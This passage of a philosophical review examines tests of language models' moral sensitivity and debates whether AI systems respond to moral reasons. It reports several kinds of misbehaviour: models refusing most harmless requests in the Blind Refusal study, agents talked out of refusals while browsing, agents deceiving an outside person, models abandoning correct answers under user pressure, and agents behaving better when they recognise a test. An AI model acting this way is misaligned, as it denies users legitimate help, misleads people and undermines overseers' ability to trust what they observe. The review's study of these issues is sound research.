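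The researchers turned the results into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which also works for ranking chess players. If a language model's score relative to the human answers is β, the probability that its answer beats the human one is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β))

A β score of 0 means an even chance of winning a comparison. Four of the six models did significantly better than the human respondents at identifying relevant features. The best of them, GPT-4o, had a β of 0.33, which means a 58% chance of winning. No model did significantly worse than the humans on any of the five tasks.

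These cases came from published collections, so they might have been in the models' training data. For a second experiment, Kilov and colleagues took twelve cases from an unpublished collection, removed morally loaded language and hid the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. They also recruited professional philosophers. This time three models did significantly worse than the general public at identifying relevant features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored lowest, with a β of −0.35, or a 41% chance of winning. The other three models and the philosophers did about as well as the public.

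The reversal suggests that standard tests overstate the models' abilities. But the second experiment both used new cases and added irrelevant details, so we cannot tell how much the models had relied on remembering the old cases and how much the details distracted them. The assessors also changed, from mostly North American to mostly British. The human standard was higher than it looks, because the researchers picked the best human answer to each case but took each model's first answer. All the models date from early 2025 or before.

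Lazar has since written that models are better than humans, including philosophers, at finding the relevant features of written cases. The twelve-case comparison does not support his claim about philosophers. They took part only in the second experiment, where no model did significantly better than the public at this task.

Twelve cases, all about dealings between individuals, cannot show much about range. Many of the same researchers therefore tested eight newer models on 1,000 cases in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*. They asked each model to list the morally relevant features of a case, then asked again after adding noise (a short emotional story, irrelevant details or an unrelated chat). A model that understands the case should list the same features each time.

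To compare thousands of lists without human markers, the researchers used another model to convert each feature into a vector, a string of numbers that represents its meaning. They measured how alike two features were by the cosine similarity of their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way. They then matched each feature in one list with the most similar feature in the other and averaged the similarities.

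The eight models had average scores between 0.80 and 0.86. Lists for unrelated cases had average similarities between 0.57 and 0.69, depending on the model, so the models' lists were still about the same case. A much weaker model, with half a billion parameters, scored close to the level for unrelated cases under several kinds of noise, which shows that the measure can detect failure. The noise often changed how many features the eight models listed. The researchers think this mostly reflects how finely a model divides up the same content, but they cannot rule out a real change in which features it detected.

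An average can hide the loss of a whole reason. Suppose that a model lists ten features of a case, and nine of them have close matches in the noisy version, with a similarity of 0.87. The tenth is the promise to Ben, which the model has now forgotten, so its nearest match has a similarity of only 0.60. The average is

(9 × 0.87 + 0.60) ÷ 10 = 0.843

This is a typical score for the models in the study, although the model has stopped responding to promises. The method also measures stability, not correctness. The researchers point out that a model that gave the same generic list for every case would look perfectly stable. They rely on earlier comparisons with humans to show that models do well on the cases without noise.

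### Why coverage depends on the taxonomy

The 1,000 cases are an unusually systematic attempt to cover different kinds of moral reasons and situations. The kinds of reasons come from Moral Foundations Theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed in 2004 and which also supplied the five concerns in the questionnaires used to study psychopathy. Each of the five foundations has a positive and a negative pole, such as care and harm, which makes ten poles. A case can involve one pole or a pair of poles from different foundations. The ten single poles and 40 possible pairs (10 × 8 ÷ 2) make 50 combinations. These are crossed with four social settings (personal relationships, professional life, society and its institutions, and outsiders) to give 200 cells with about five cases in each.

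This grid gives every foundation equal prominence. Sanctity, which the questionnaires call purity, appears in 18 of the 50 combinations (two alone and 16 with another foundation), though many utilitarians would deny that it provides moral reasons of its own. Promises, gratitude and reparation, which Ross lists separately, have no category here, so a model that overlooked promises might still score almost as well. The researchers chose the theory only as a way to sample cases, and say that another taxonomy could replace it. It would be worth generating a second set of cases from Ross's duties to check whether the same models score highest.

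The way the researchers filled the grid also limits what the test can detect. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed themes, GPT-5.4 wrote 4,532 cases from them, and the researchers cut these to 1,000. Both models were also among the eight tested. A model is unlikely to build a case around a kind of reason it does not recognise, so the set may leave out the reasons these models miss.

To check that each case had enough moral content, the researchers scored its wording against a dictionary of more than 3,000 words with moral associations. They rejected cases with too low a share of moral words and preferred the clearest examples in each cell. But words like "betrayed" and "cruel" give a model a strong clue about what matters, which is why Kilov and colleagues had removed such language from their second experiment. When Chloe mentions that her violent former husband visits his mother on Fridays, she uses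 only one word that suggests danger and doesn't refer to the rota, so a model could do well on all 1,000 cases and still schedule her for Friday night.

### From text to video

*NoRA* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses first-person video of everyday activities, which avoids some of the selection that goes into written cases. Annotators spent 30 to 45 minutes on each of 190 clips, recording the visible facts, the reasons those facts provide and the reasonable next actions. Twelve models then had to work out the same three things using frames from about five seconds of video.

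The researchers gave each model three scores per clip. A measures how well it recovers the reasonable actions, F how well it recovers the facts, and S how well it connects facts and reasons to the right actions. They combined these as a geometric mean:

R = (A × F × S)^(1/3)

A zero on any component makes the total zero, as with the product of range and precision. The best model, GPT-5.2, averaged 0.385. It scored higher on recovering facts (0.423) than on recovering the set of reasonable actions (0.368), as did most of the other models.

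In one clip, the person wearing the camera is holding out a shuttlecock to a nearby player. The model Qwen3-VL-8B predicted that the wearer would serve it over the net. The predicted action scored well because it was close to the right activity, but the model's reasons were about keeping a rally going and did not account for the player waiting to take the shuttlecock. Scoring only the predicted action would have missed most of this error.

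Sensible people can score low on this test, for example by proposing a reasonable action that the annotators did not list, so a score of 0.385 does not mean 38.5% of full competence. Three people each watched the same 30 clips and proposed one action per clip. Their actions scored an average of 0.257 against the annotations, while GPT-5.2's single chosen action scored 0.370 on the full set. Li and colleagues stress that this was not a controlled comparison. In addition, many of the clips concern safety, coordination or manners more than morality.

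Video also brings back the problem of channels. A model that fails to detect that the wearer is holding the shuttlecock out may still be able to recognise that one should not keep people waiting. The separate score for facts helps show where such a failure lies, but errors in perception still lower the overall score. Lazar, who worked on the study, makes no definitive claim about how well models reason about visual input.

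### Expert rubrics and the missing human baseline

To test precision, researchers need a standard for good reasoning about a case, even when people disagree about the answer. *MoReBench* (2025), by Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues, uses rubrics, which are lists of criteria for marking an answer. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 scenarios. Each criterion has a weight, from +3 for something essential to −3 for something seriously harmful.

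A rubric for the Friday rota might give +3 for noticing that Ana's child is ill, +2 for checking whether the promise to Ben still holds, and −3 for advising the manager to lie to Ben. An answer that mentions the child but omits the promise meets 6 out of 8 points by weight, or 75%, with 3 for mentioning the child and 3 for not advising a lie.

Criteria about whether an answer identifies a consideration test range, and criteria about how it weighs one consideration against another test precision. On average, the reasoning that the models produced before answering satisfied 81.1% of the criteria for avoiding harmful advice, but only 52.7% of those for identifying considerations and 47.9% of those for bringing considerations together logically. The models' scores barely correlated with their results on tests of mathematics, coding or general knowledge.

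According to Lazar, the best models satisfied about 60–70% of the rubrics overall. Ordinary people never did the same task, so it is hard to know whether this is good. If an adequacy threshold depends on comparison with ordinary adults, a score of 70% does not show whether a model meets it.

While checking the rubrics, Chiu and colleagues collected some expert answers, of about 500 words each, for 30 cases. The experts' best efforts averaged 0.53, and other experts, who argued for the opposite conclusions, averaged 0.55. It is unclear whether the experts did better or worse than the models, because the paper describes two scales. Its formula counts a satisfied criterion as positive and an unsatisfied one as negative, so the 75% answer about the rota would score (6 − 2) ÷ 8 = 0.5. On that scale, the experts satisfied about 77% of the rubrics by weight. The paper also describes a scale from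 0 to 100, and if the experts' scores are read as percentages, they are lower than those of the best models.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, tried a fairer comparison by giving models the same task as the experts. They asked models to write rubrics for 100 of the cases, then used the MoReBench judge, a language model, to decide whether the main point of each expert criterion appeared in the model's rubric.

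| Model | Expert content in the model's rubric | Score for its ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

Zhu and Lazar conclude that models know far more about what matters than their ordinary answers suggest. They also found that about 44% of the expert rubrics broke MoReBench's own rule that criteria should be general. When they rewrote those rubrics to follow the rule, the models' original answers gained 18.4 points on average.

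The two LLaMA rows are a reason for caution about the 89% figure. Both models are small and old, yet one of them captured more of the experts' content than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zhu and Lazar take this as a sign that even small models have enough moral knowledge. But the measure is a hit rate with no penalty for false alarms, so a model can score well by listing everything that might conceivably matter.

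In 100 cases, 11 of the larger models produced 5,748 criteria that the experts' rubrics lacked, while the experts' rubrics contained 2,542 that the models' lacked. The models may have a wider range than the experts showed if these additional criteria are relevant, but if they are mostly padding, the high capture rates are weaker evidence of range. GPT-5.4 helped to decide which criteria were unique, and it may have favored its own rubrics, which had the highest ratio of unique model criteria to unique expert criteria, 4.44 to 1. Zhu and Lazar counted a criterion as unique only if a separate similarity measure supported this, which reduces the risk of bias but doesn't remove it.

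The gap between the two columns may be the more useful result. LLaMA 3.1 8B's score drops by almost 33 points when it has to answer the case instead of listing criteria, whereas Claude Opus 4.6's drops by about 18. A list of criteria shows which considerations a model can produce on request, but an ordinary answer is better evidence of which ones it will use.

### Irrelevant stories and changes of wording

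Andrew Shaw and colleagues tested models' robustness in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026). Zhu and Lazar report that unrelated emotional material could shift models' moral judgements by more than 30% in these tests, even in cases with little ambiguity.

This result and that of the 1,000-case study could both be right, although they seem to conflict. The 1,000-case study borrowed 30 of the same stories and found that the models' lists of relevant features stayed stable. A manager who has just read a sad story may still list Ana's sick child, Ben's promise and Chloe's run of nights, but give the child more weight than she did an hour earlier, and so might make a different decision. The stories may therefore disturb how models weigh reasons more than whether they detect them. To find out, researchers would have to collect lists, weights and verdicts from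 the same models on the same cases.

Changes in wording can have a similar effect. In 2022 work described by Kilov and colleagues, Joshua Albrecht and colleagues reversed models' ethical verdicts by rewording cases without altering their moral content. Those models had scored above human level on a standard ethics test. Today's models are far more capable, so the result is better evidence of the weakness of such tests than of how precisely current models respond to moral reasons.

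### Rules that have lost their authority

Lazar's study with Pattison and Manuali, *Blind Refusal* (2026), tests whether models notice defeaters. It compares how models respond to requests for help getting around a defeated rule, such as an unjust or absurd one, with how they respond to control requests, where the rule deserves compliance.

The models gave usable help in 24.6% of 19,430 responses to requests about defeated rules. In the rest, they refused or offered sympathy, general information or a referral to legal channels. They helped with 4.2% of the control requests. The models can therefore tell the two groups of requests apart to some extent (d′ is about 1.0 when all models are pooled), but they lean heavily towards withholding help. The pooled figure doesn't show the large differences between companies' models.

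Some refusals might be sensible, because information that helps one person evade an absurd rule could help another do harm. The researchers therefore separated the requests that an automated check classed as safe. The models still refused 59.6% of these. They helped most often (32.9%) when the rule came from a body with no authority to impose it, and least often (22.7%) when the rule was fair in general but the user had a good case for an exception. We might expect this pattern from an agent that finds it easier to recognise a bad rule than to recognise when a good rule does not fit the case.

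A refusal alone does not show whether the model failed to notice that the rule was defeated, which would be a failure of receptivity, or noticed and refused anyway, which would be a failure of reactivity. Researchers could separate the two by asking the model whether the user ought to follow the rule, and then asking it for help in a fresh conversation. If the model answered that the rule had no authority but still refused to help with a harmless request, the company would have to change how it trains the model to act, because better moral knowledge would not solve the problem.

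### Seven steps of the same reason

Lazar, Elena Ajayi and Angelica Chowdhury, in *Incoherent Values?* (2026), tested whether models' preferences strengthen as a reason does. They used series of seven statements, which they call ladders, in which one factor gradually increases. A ladder about Ana's child, for example, might run from a slight cold to emergency surgery.

The researchers asked models to choose between each statement on a ladder and some fixed alternative, such as keeping the promise to Ben. They repeated each choice 20 times, with the order reversed in half of them, and recorded how often the statement from the ladder won. If w₁ is the winning rate for the first step and w₇ for the last, a coherent model should satisfy

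w₁ ≤ w₂ ≤ w₃ ≤ w₄ ≤ w₅ ≤ w₆ ≤ w₇

With 100 ladders and 30 alternatives, this comes to 100 × 30 × 7 × 20 = 420,000 choices per model. Asking for choices instead of ratings also avoids the problem that models favour certain numbers because these are common in their training data.

Lazar reports scores of 70–80% for the best models and 10% for GLM 4.5 Base, which was trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. Lazar describes the score as the share of cases that break the rule, but the comparison makes sense only if it is the share that follow it. When the researchers asked the models directly about the steps on a ladder, the models put them in the expected order about 97% of the time. So the models usually rank surgery as more serious than a cold, but their choices between the child's illness and something else do not always reflect that ranking.

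Some of the violations may be due to chance. Suppose a model's true winning rates for two neighbouring steps are 50% and 55%. With only 20 choices at each step, the weaker statement will win more often than the stronger one nearly a third of the time. Unless the scoring allows for this, even a perfectly coherent model would fall short of 100%.

The test also covers only part of precision. A model could pass by ignoring everything up to a high fever and then giving the child absolute priority, because its winning rates would never fall. The test doesn't measure whether the model gives illness the right weight compared with promises. Many of the statements come from an earlier study of models' general preferences, so not every ladder concerns a moral reason.

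Lazar noticed that models were more coherent about the kinds of statement that companies are likely to cover when they train models to behave well. Lazar and colleagues have yet to test whether this training explains the difference. If it does, range and precision are connected. A model might respond precisely to familiar kinds of moral reason and erratically to the rest, so we could not assume that its precision on a standard test extends across its whole range. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* also assesses models by the structure of their judgements instead of comparing them with humans, and concludes that AI agents built on language models lack the prerequisites for coherent alignment.

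### Who writes and marks the tests

A model may do well on a test because it has seen the questions before. Chiu and colleagues keep 500 of the 1,000 MoReBench scenarios private for this reason. Researchers can also generate new cases automatically whenever the old ones have leaked into training data. But if the new cases are generated by the same method, a model that has learned the method's patterns may still answer them easily.

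Researchers often use a language model to mark answers because people cannot mark tens of thousands of them. Chiu and colleagues compared several candidates with expert markers and chose GPT-oss-120b, which scored 76.3 on a scale where 100 means full agreement with the experts' decisions. GPT-5 scored only slightly higher, at 77.5, and cost 80 times as much. A model's random errors will partly cancel out over thousands of criteria, but consistent biases will remain. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* cites evidence that model judges favour longer answers and answers that resemble their own.

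Using a model to judge moral sensitivity is also circular, because a judge model that does not treat a promise as morally relevant will not mark an answer down for leaving it out. Human markers do not easily solve the problem, since many people who take part in online surveys now use language models to answer. The same paper cites estimates that between 30% and 90% of responses on such platforms may be unreliable, so the scale of the problem is largely uncertain. For the central claims about a model, it would be safer to have experts mark a random sample of answers in person and check how closely the automatic scores agree with theirs.

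### Judging and doing

In most of these tests, a model writes about a case, and a good analysis does not guarantee good conduct. Lazar distinguishes analytical competence, the ability to recognise and understand reasons, from practical competence, the disposition to act on them. The two correspond roughly to receptivity and reactivity. Lazar points out that a person can have either without the other, since some people know what is right and do not do it, while others are very bad at moral argument and behave well.

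For AI systems, the difference matters most when they work as agents, carrying out tasks by using a browser, sending messages or running code. An agent drawing up the care home's rota might have an inbox with 200 emails, one of which mentions Ana's child, and instructions to keep overtime low. While working on the rota, it has to notice that email without being asked to list morally relevant features, and then accept a more expensive rota because of it.

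There is some evidence that models that behave well in conversation do not always do so when they act as agents. Kilov and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Priyanshu Kumar and colleagues, which found that models trained to refuse harmful requests were easy to talk out of refusing when they operated a web browser. This finding is old for the field. The paper also compares only what the models did in the two settings, and does not record how they assessed the requests.

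Lazar gives a more recent example from late 2025. While preparing *Blind Refusal*, Lazar asked two coding agents to search online forums for people who wanted to get round unjust or absurd rules. OpenAI's Codex flatly refused. Anthropic's Claude was reluctant, explained why, and went ahead after Lazar had answered its concerns. Claude's conduct seems to change when the reasons do. But this is one user's experience, and Claude might have accepted any reassurance. A better test would also give it some bad answers to its concerns, such as that the forum's users deserve no privacy, and check whether it refuses.

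In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found that agents under test deceived an outside person. This is evidence about the agents' conduct, but we would also need to know how the same agents judge such deception when asked.

A direct comparison would present the same moral reason to the same model twice, once as a question and once in the middle of a task. In an invented example, a model judges 90 out of 100 cases correctly and acts accordingly in 54 of those 90 when they come up in its work. It therefore acts on the reasons it recognises 60% of the time (54 ÷ 90). If it also does the right thing in six of the ten cases it misjudged, it acts rightly in 60 cases overall, but in those six it was probably following a proxy or was right by chance.

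Even with this design, an agent could fail the task because it didn't notice a relevant fact. The rota agent may agree that a sick child matters but have missed the email. The researchers could check by asking it afterwards what the email said, or by repeating the task with the email at the top of the inbox. They would also have to make the task realistic enough that the model does not recognise it as a test, since it might behave better if it did. Lazar mentions this difficulty when discussing plans to extend *Blind Refusal* to more extreme cases.

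Lazar suspects that no fundamental obstacle prevents analytical competence from being turned into practical competence. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* suggests that further training could do this by rewarding a model for acting on moral knowledge it already has. Both claims are predictions, and a care home should not rely on them when deciding whether to let an agent send out the rota unchecked.

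The table shows which axis and which half of responsiveness each test covers. Only *Blind Refusal* bears directly on reactivity, and only for one kind of action, giving or withholding help in a conversation.

| Test | Axis | Half of responsiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve cases (Kilov and colleagues) | Range within personal dilemmas, and some precision in weighing | Receptivity |
| 1,000 cases with added noise (*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*) | Range within one taxonomy, and robustness to noise | Receptivity |
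| First-person video (Li and colleagues) | Range of facts and actions, and precision in linking them | Receptivity, as the models only propose actions |
| Expert rubrics (*MoReBench*) | Both | Receptivity |
| Rubrics written by models (Zhu and Lazar) | Mostly range | Receptivity |
| Emotional distractors (*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*) | Precision: robustness | Receptivity |
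| Defeated rules (*Blind Refusal*) | Precision: defeaters | Reactivity, though a refusal may also come from poor receptivity |
| Seven-step ladders (*Incoherent Values?*) | Precision: whether preference rises with the strength of a reason | Receptivity |

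## Whether AI systems respond to moral reasons as such

Suppose the care home lets an AI model draw up the staff rota. The model notices the email about Ana's child without prompting, weighs the illness sensibly against the promise to Ben, drops the promise when Ben's lie comes to light, and produces a more expensive rota as a result. If it did this reliably in many kinds of case, it would have a wide range and high precision. Many philosophers would still deny that it was a moral agent, often on the grounds that it would only be doing what its makers had rewarded.

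### Approval as a proxy

Semler develops this objection from how companies train chatbots. A language model first learns to predict text from a vast body of writing, some of it racist or dangerous. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank different replies to the same prompt, and a second model learns to predict their rankings. The developers use these predictions as a reward and adjust the language model until its replies score highly.

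A man might skip a sexist joke only because the women in the room would stop talking to him. His reason is not a moral one, and he would tell the joke to a different audience. Semler thinks that all the reasons of OpenAI's ChatGPT, if it has any, are similarly non-moral, so at best it acts in accordance with moral reasons without acting for them. It avoids sexist text because people ranked such text low, and it would produce sexist text if they had ranked it highly.

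Semler intends this to hold even if AI systems can act for reasons in a minimal sense. The philosopher Patrick Butlin argued in 2021 that some of them can, without having beliefs or desires. These systems learn which states are likely to follow from each action, look several steps ahead, and choose the action with the highest expected total reward. Facts about what will follow then count for or against an action, relative to the system's goal. Semler replies that a chatbot's goal would be to satisfy human raters, so its reasons would concern their preferences. Butlin's argument probably doesn't cover chatbots anyway, because the second model in RLHF predicts ratings, not what will follow from an action.

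The comparison with the man treats two different claims as one. He would tell the joke tonight if tonight's audience liked such jokes, whereas the chatbot would behave differently now if its raters had had different preferences during training. After training, the chatbot can reply without input from the raters or from the model that predicted their rankings. It may be more like a woman whose parents praised her for being kind, and who is now kind to people her parents will never meet. She might have become cruel if they had praised cruelty, but it doesn't follow that she is kind in order to win approval.

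Sekatskaya (2026) argues in *Against Coercion* that critics who dismiss models trained to predict text as mere predictors confuse what the training rewards with the mechanism a model develops to earn the reward. Similarly, a model trained on approval might learn to guess what raters like, or it might learn to represent people's needs and respond to those, since the raters were often responding to them too. Sekatskaya is nevertheless pessimistic about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), because most raters are not experts in ethics and tend to reward confidence and neat formatting, so a model can learn shortcuts to their approval.

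Semler accepts that children also learn partly from scolding and praise. But on this view, children later develop the ability to reflect critically on moral principles, whereas systems that learn from patterns and ratings do not seem able to develop it. Semler thinks nothing else would enable these systems to recognise moral reasons as moral. This requirement seems too strong. Three-year-olds say that hitting is wrong even if the teacher allows it, so they can distinguish a moral reason from an adult's permission long before they can reflect on principles.

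We can learn little from a model's words about whether it responds to moral reasons as such, as a test based on Kohlberg's stages of moral development shows. In 2023, Tanmay and colleagues asked language models to resolve moral dilemmas and pick out the most important considerations. GPT-4 did about as well as graduate students. It reached the stage of reasoning from general principles, a later stage than seeking approval, even though RLHF had rewarded it for winning approval. Semler suspects that its training data contained examples of such reasoning, and adds that a model can state a moral reason without having relied on it.

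### Where approval and the moral reason diverge

A model that follows raters' approval and a model that follows the moral reason will behave alike as long as raters approve of the right answer. To tell them apart, researchers need cases in which raters would prefer the wrong answer. They could look for moral questions on which the model that predicts raters' rankings gives the worse reply a higher score. They could then vary the moral reason and the predicted approval separately.

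The table gives invented results for a rota model. Each figure is the share of cases in which it spares Ana the night shift.

| | Raters would prefer to spare Ana | Raters would prefer to roster Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Her child is ill | 95% | 80% |
| Her child is well | 40% | 10% |

The two rows would be identical if the model responded only to approval, and the two columns would be identical if it responded only to the child's illness. The illness raises the share by 55 percentage points in the first column and 70 in the second, an average of 62.5. Approval raises it by 15 points in the first row and 30 in the second, an average of 22.5. This model mostly responds to the illness, but approval sometimes leads it to the wrong decision.

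Some evidence suggests that earlier models were swayed by the user's approval. Semler cites a 2023 study by Wang, Yue and Sun in which models answered difficult questions correctly, then often changed their answers when the user objected, even if the objection was invalid. The study would be worth repeating with current models and moral questions.

A bad result on such a test would be more informative than a good one. If Ana's child made no difference once approval was held constant, we could conclude that the model follows approval in cases of this kind. If the child accounted for the whole difference, we would have ruled out only one proxy. The model might still be reacting to the word "hospital", and we would have to test for that separately, as we would with a person.

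This sort of test cannot show whether a model follows what is right or its estimate of what well-informed, kind people would approve of, if the two always coincide. Some moral theories define rightness roughly as what such people would approve of, so it is unclear why we should call their approval a proxy at all. The test also doesn't show whether the model thinks of the child's illness as a moral reason. If responding to a moral reason as such requires thinking of it that way, Huck Finn doesn't meet the requirement, because he believes he is doing wrong when he helps Jim.

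### Borrowed moral judgements

Gudmunsen thinks a machine could respond adequately to moral reasons and still fail to be a moral agent, because its judgements would not be its own. Gudmunsen's example is the imaginary Moral Decision Machine, which finds a matching case in a record of human decisions and does what the human did. One objection is that the machine responds only to ordinary facts, such as who is in the building and what time it is, and not to moral reasons. Gudmunsen answers that moral reasons depend on such facts, so two situations with the same ordinary facts cannot differ morally, and that the machine responds to a reason by responding to the facts that make it up.

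Another objection is that the machine uses other people's judgement. Gudmunsen replies that someone who uses a calculator to respond to a reason is still the one responding, and that the machine's dependence on its database is no more a problem than a person's dependence on a brain.

Recording enough cases also seems impossible, since no two situations are exactly alike. Gudmunsen requires cases to match only in the relevant respects, so a driver on the phone may count as the same as any other distracted driver. But someone has to decide which differences are relevant, and this is a large part of moral judgement. A machine that treated Chloe's Friday night like anyone else's would overlook her former husband's visits. Whoever sets the machine's margin of error does some of the responding to moral reasons for it.

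The argument against the machine's moral agency starts from an example by Alison Hills. Eleanor enjoys eating meat, but a friend she knows to be reliable tells her that it is wrong, and she accepts this without further thought. Many people feel that she has gone wrong somehow, though they would not object to her relying on her friend for a train time. Philosophers use the term "moral deference" for treating another person's word as settling a moral question.

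They disagree about what is wrong with it. Hills thinks that Eleanor lacks moral understanding, so she may not realise that eating chicken is wrong too. Robert Howell and Andreas Mogensen object that her belief does not express her own character and values. Sarah McGrath and Paulina Sliwa point out that it is difficult to identify people with better moral judgement than one's own.

Gudmunsen argues that, of the objections to moral deference, only the one based on character and values counts against the Moral Decision Machine. Humans are moral experts compared with the machine, so it is as justified in relying on them as a blind person is in relying on directions. Gudmunsen also credits the machine with moral understanding because it responds adequately. This seems too quick, since Gudmunsen concedes elsewhere that the machine might be unable to express, identify or understand the reasons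 it responds to. If deference undermines autonomy, the machine is not responsible for what it does and so, on Gudmunsen's definition, is not a moral agent, however wide the range of moral reasons it responds to.

The same may be true of systems that learn from a supervisor's feedback. Gudmunsen regards language models as a borderline case, with good reason. Eleanor takes one friend's word, whereas a language model learns from the writing of millions of people who disagree about meat and much else, so it cannot simply adopt what it has read. People also get most of their moral views from others, and we do not usually say they are deferring if they can question those views and apply them to new cases.

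Gudmunsen thinks the deeper problem is that AI systems are designed. On this account, an agent is not autonomous in an action if the action's "causal source", the earlier factor whose connection with the action holds most firmly when other circumstances vary, is something that other agents did. Designers often fix what their systems do this firmly, while parents rarely have that much control over their children's conduct, though they influence it. Companies' models differ widely in how often they refuse to help people evade unjust rules, which suggests that developers' choices matter a great deal. Gudmunsen therefore hopes for artificial agents that evolve in a simulated environment instead.

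Critics of this kind of view reply that an agent's history cannot matter unless it makes a difference to what the agent is like now. Suppose a laboratory builds an exact copy of Paul on Thursday, and on Friday the copy watches the football instead of ringing Dan. It sees the same reasons as Paul and cares as little about them. If the builders arranged this, they should answer for it, but it is hard to see why Ana should resent the copy any less than she would resent Paul. Someone who shares Gudmunsen's view will say that the copy's indifference really belongs to its builders. On either view, the copy has the same range and precision as Paul.

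### Moral understanding

Hills also sets out six abilities needed to understand why something is so. In the table, the claim is that it would be wrong to roster Ana on Friday, and the explanation is that her sick child needs her. The similar claim is about Ben, whose father is dying.

| Ability | Example |
|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation | A colleague explains why rostering Ana would be wrong, and the manager follows |
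| Explain it in one's own words | She explains it to the director |
| Draw the conclusion from the explanation | She hears that Ana's sick child needs her, and concludes that rostering Ana would be wrong |
| Draw a similar conclusion from a similar explanation | She hears about Ben's father, and concludes that rostering Ben would be wrong |
| Give the right explanation for the claim | She hears that rostering Ana would be wrong, and works out why |
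| Give the right explanation for a similar claim | She hears that rostering Ben would be wrong, and works out why |

Semler argues that language models often seem to have all six abilities but lack robust versions of them, particularly of the last three. In a 2024 study by Almeida and colleagues, models' answers to moral and legal questions correlated with people's but differed systematically from them. Other studies found more general weaknesses in reasoning. Models struggled to complete "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", which requires them to identify Stevie Wonder first and then his mother. Their accuracy at multiplication fell from nearly perfect to zero as the numbers got longer, apparently because the models had learned surface patterns in the digits.

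This evidence is weaker than it looks. A model can differ from most people without misunderstanding, and someone who is bad at long multiplication may understand very well why it is wrong to humiliate a colleague. The models tested were also much worse at multi-step reasoning than their successors. More recent tests, in which models analysed unfamiliar moral cases and listed what mattered in them, bear more directly on Hills's abilities. Researchers could test the last two abilities by giving a model correct verdicts on new cases, mixed with some incorrect ones, and checking whether it explains the correct verdicts and objects to the incorrect ones.

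Sliwa holds that moral understanding consists in knowing right from wrong, not in being able to explain it. A person may know that something is wrong without being able to say why. For example, a care worker may be sure that it is wrong to talk over a resident's head, and never do it, yet be unable to explain why it is wrong. Sliwa's account would make moral understanding easier for AI systems to have, if they can have knowledge at all.

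Semler doubts that AI systems can respond to moral reasons as such, partly because they may lack beliefs, and partly because they did badly on a test by Hendrycks and colleagues that covered justice, well-being, duties, virtues and everyday morality. The low scores came from models that are now obsolete. Semler also notes that Sliwa regards moral reasoning as only one of several ways to gain moral knowledge, but might not accept that something incapable of reasoning could have such knowledge. Sliwa's account seems right about the care worker. But a model's unexplained verdicts would be a poor basis for trust, because we have much less experience of when a model's verdicts are wrong than of when a colleague's are.

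### Whether responsiveness requires sentience

Phenomenal consciousness is the felt side of experience, such as the way pain hurts. Sentience is often defined more narrowly, as the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. In 2021 the philosopher Carissa Véliz argued that algorithms are "moral zombies", alluding to the philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that functions exactly like a human but has no phenomenal consciousness. Véliz thinks that moral agents must feel moved by moral reasons. In her view, when we consider doing something, we imagine the pleasure or pain it might cause, and this moves us to act or refrain. We need not have felt every kind of pain, but we could not be competent moral agents without some sense of what pain and pleasure are.

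Semler replies by asking whether each capacity that moral agency requires could exist without feeling. An agent without feelings can learn from a chart or a nurse that a resident is in pain, and can count this as a reason in deciding what to do. It can also be motivated, since a desire can lead to action without any accompanying feeling, as when someone wants a marker to write on a whiteboard. People sometimes have to resist their feelings to do the right thing, and an agent that enjoyed nothing might have fewer selfish desires to resist.

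Empathy seems to be a harder case. Elisa Aaltola argues that psychopathic people can work out what others feel but do not share it, while autistic people share others' feelings but have trouble working them out. Aaltola concludes that moral agency depends on sharing feelings. Semler answers that psychopathic people may be moral agents who behave badly, or may fall short of moral agency because they govern themselves poorly. The evidence that psychopathic people cannot recognise moral reasons is weak, which supports this reply.

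Véliz's argument is most persuasive about moral understanding. Semler argues that such understanding depends less on our own feelings than we suppose. People do not learn what depression is like from ordinary sadness. Someone who has never been a refugee can still understand why it matters that another person is one. We have no idea what suffering is like for an octopus, but we can understand why it would be wrong to make one suffer. Yet everyone in these examples has felt something, and Semler admits that no known being has moral understanding without any consciousness, which makes the claim partly speculative. Semler therefore challenges opponents to explain why knowing that pain is bad for those who feel it is not enough for moral understanding.

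A defender of Véliz could reply that the badness of pain lies in how it feels. A being that had never felt anything might know that pain is bad without knowing what is bad about it, as a person blind from birth may know that fire engines are red without knowing what red looks like. Semler responds to a similar comparison by Raffaele Rodogno that a blind person still has the concept of red and can learn how it relates to moods and other things. This is a good answer if the question is whether an agent can notice and weigh pain correctly, but it is less convincing if moral understanding includes appreciating why pain deserves that weight.

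Semler also imagines a zombie that has hurt someone, knows it did wrong, can say why, and offers compensation. It is hard to see what more we could require before holding it responsible. But anyone who agrees with Véliz will say the zombie only seems to know it did wrong, so the example is unlikely to change their mind.

Gudmunsen offers a different argument based on the claim that people competently judge which beings are moral agents without knowing which are conscious. Since we arguably know that other humans are conscious, Gudmunsen restricts the argument to non-humans. This weakens the argument, because people disagree about whether any non-humans are moral agents, and it is hard to tell whose judgements are competent.

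### Beliefs, intentions and action

If the rota model has no beliefs or intentions, it may be unable to act at all, let alone act wrongly. Semler holds that existing AI systems have neither, on both main theories of these states. Representationalists think a belief is an internal state that represents the world in a certain way. Interpretivists think a system has beliefs if attributing beliefs to it is a useful way to explain and predict its behavior. Part of Semler's evidence is that language models respond inconsistently to slight changes in a prompt. They also don't carry over what they learned in one conversation to the next, because their internal settings stay fixed after training.

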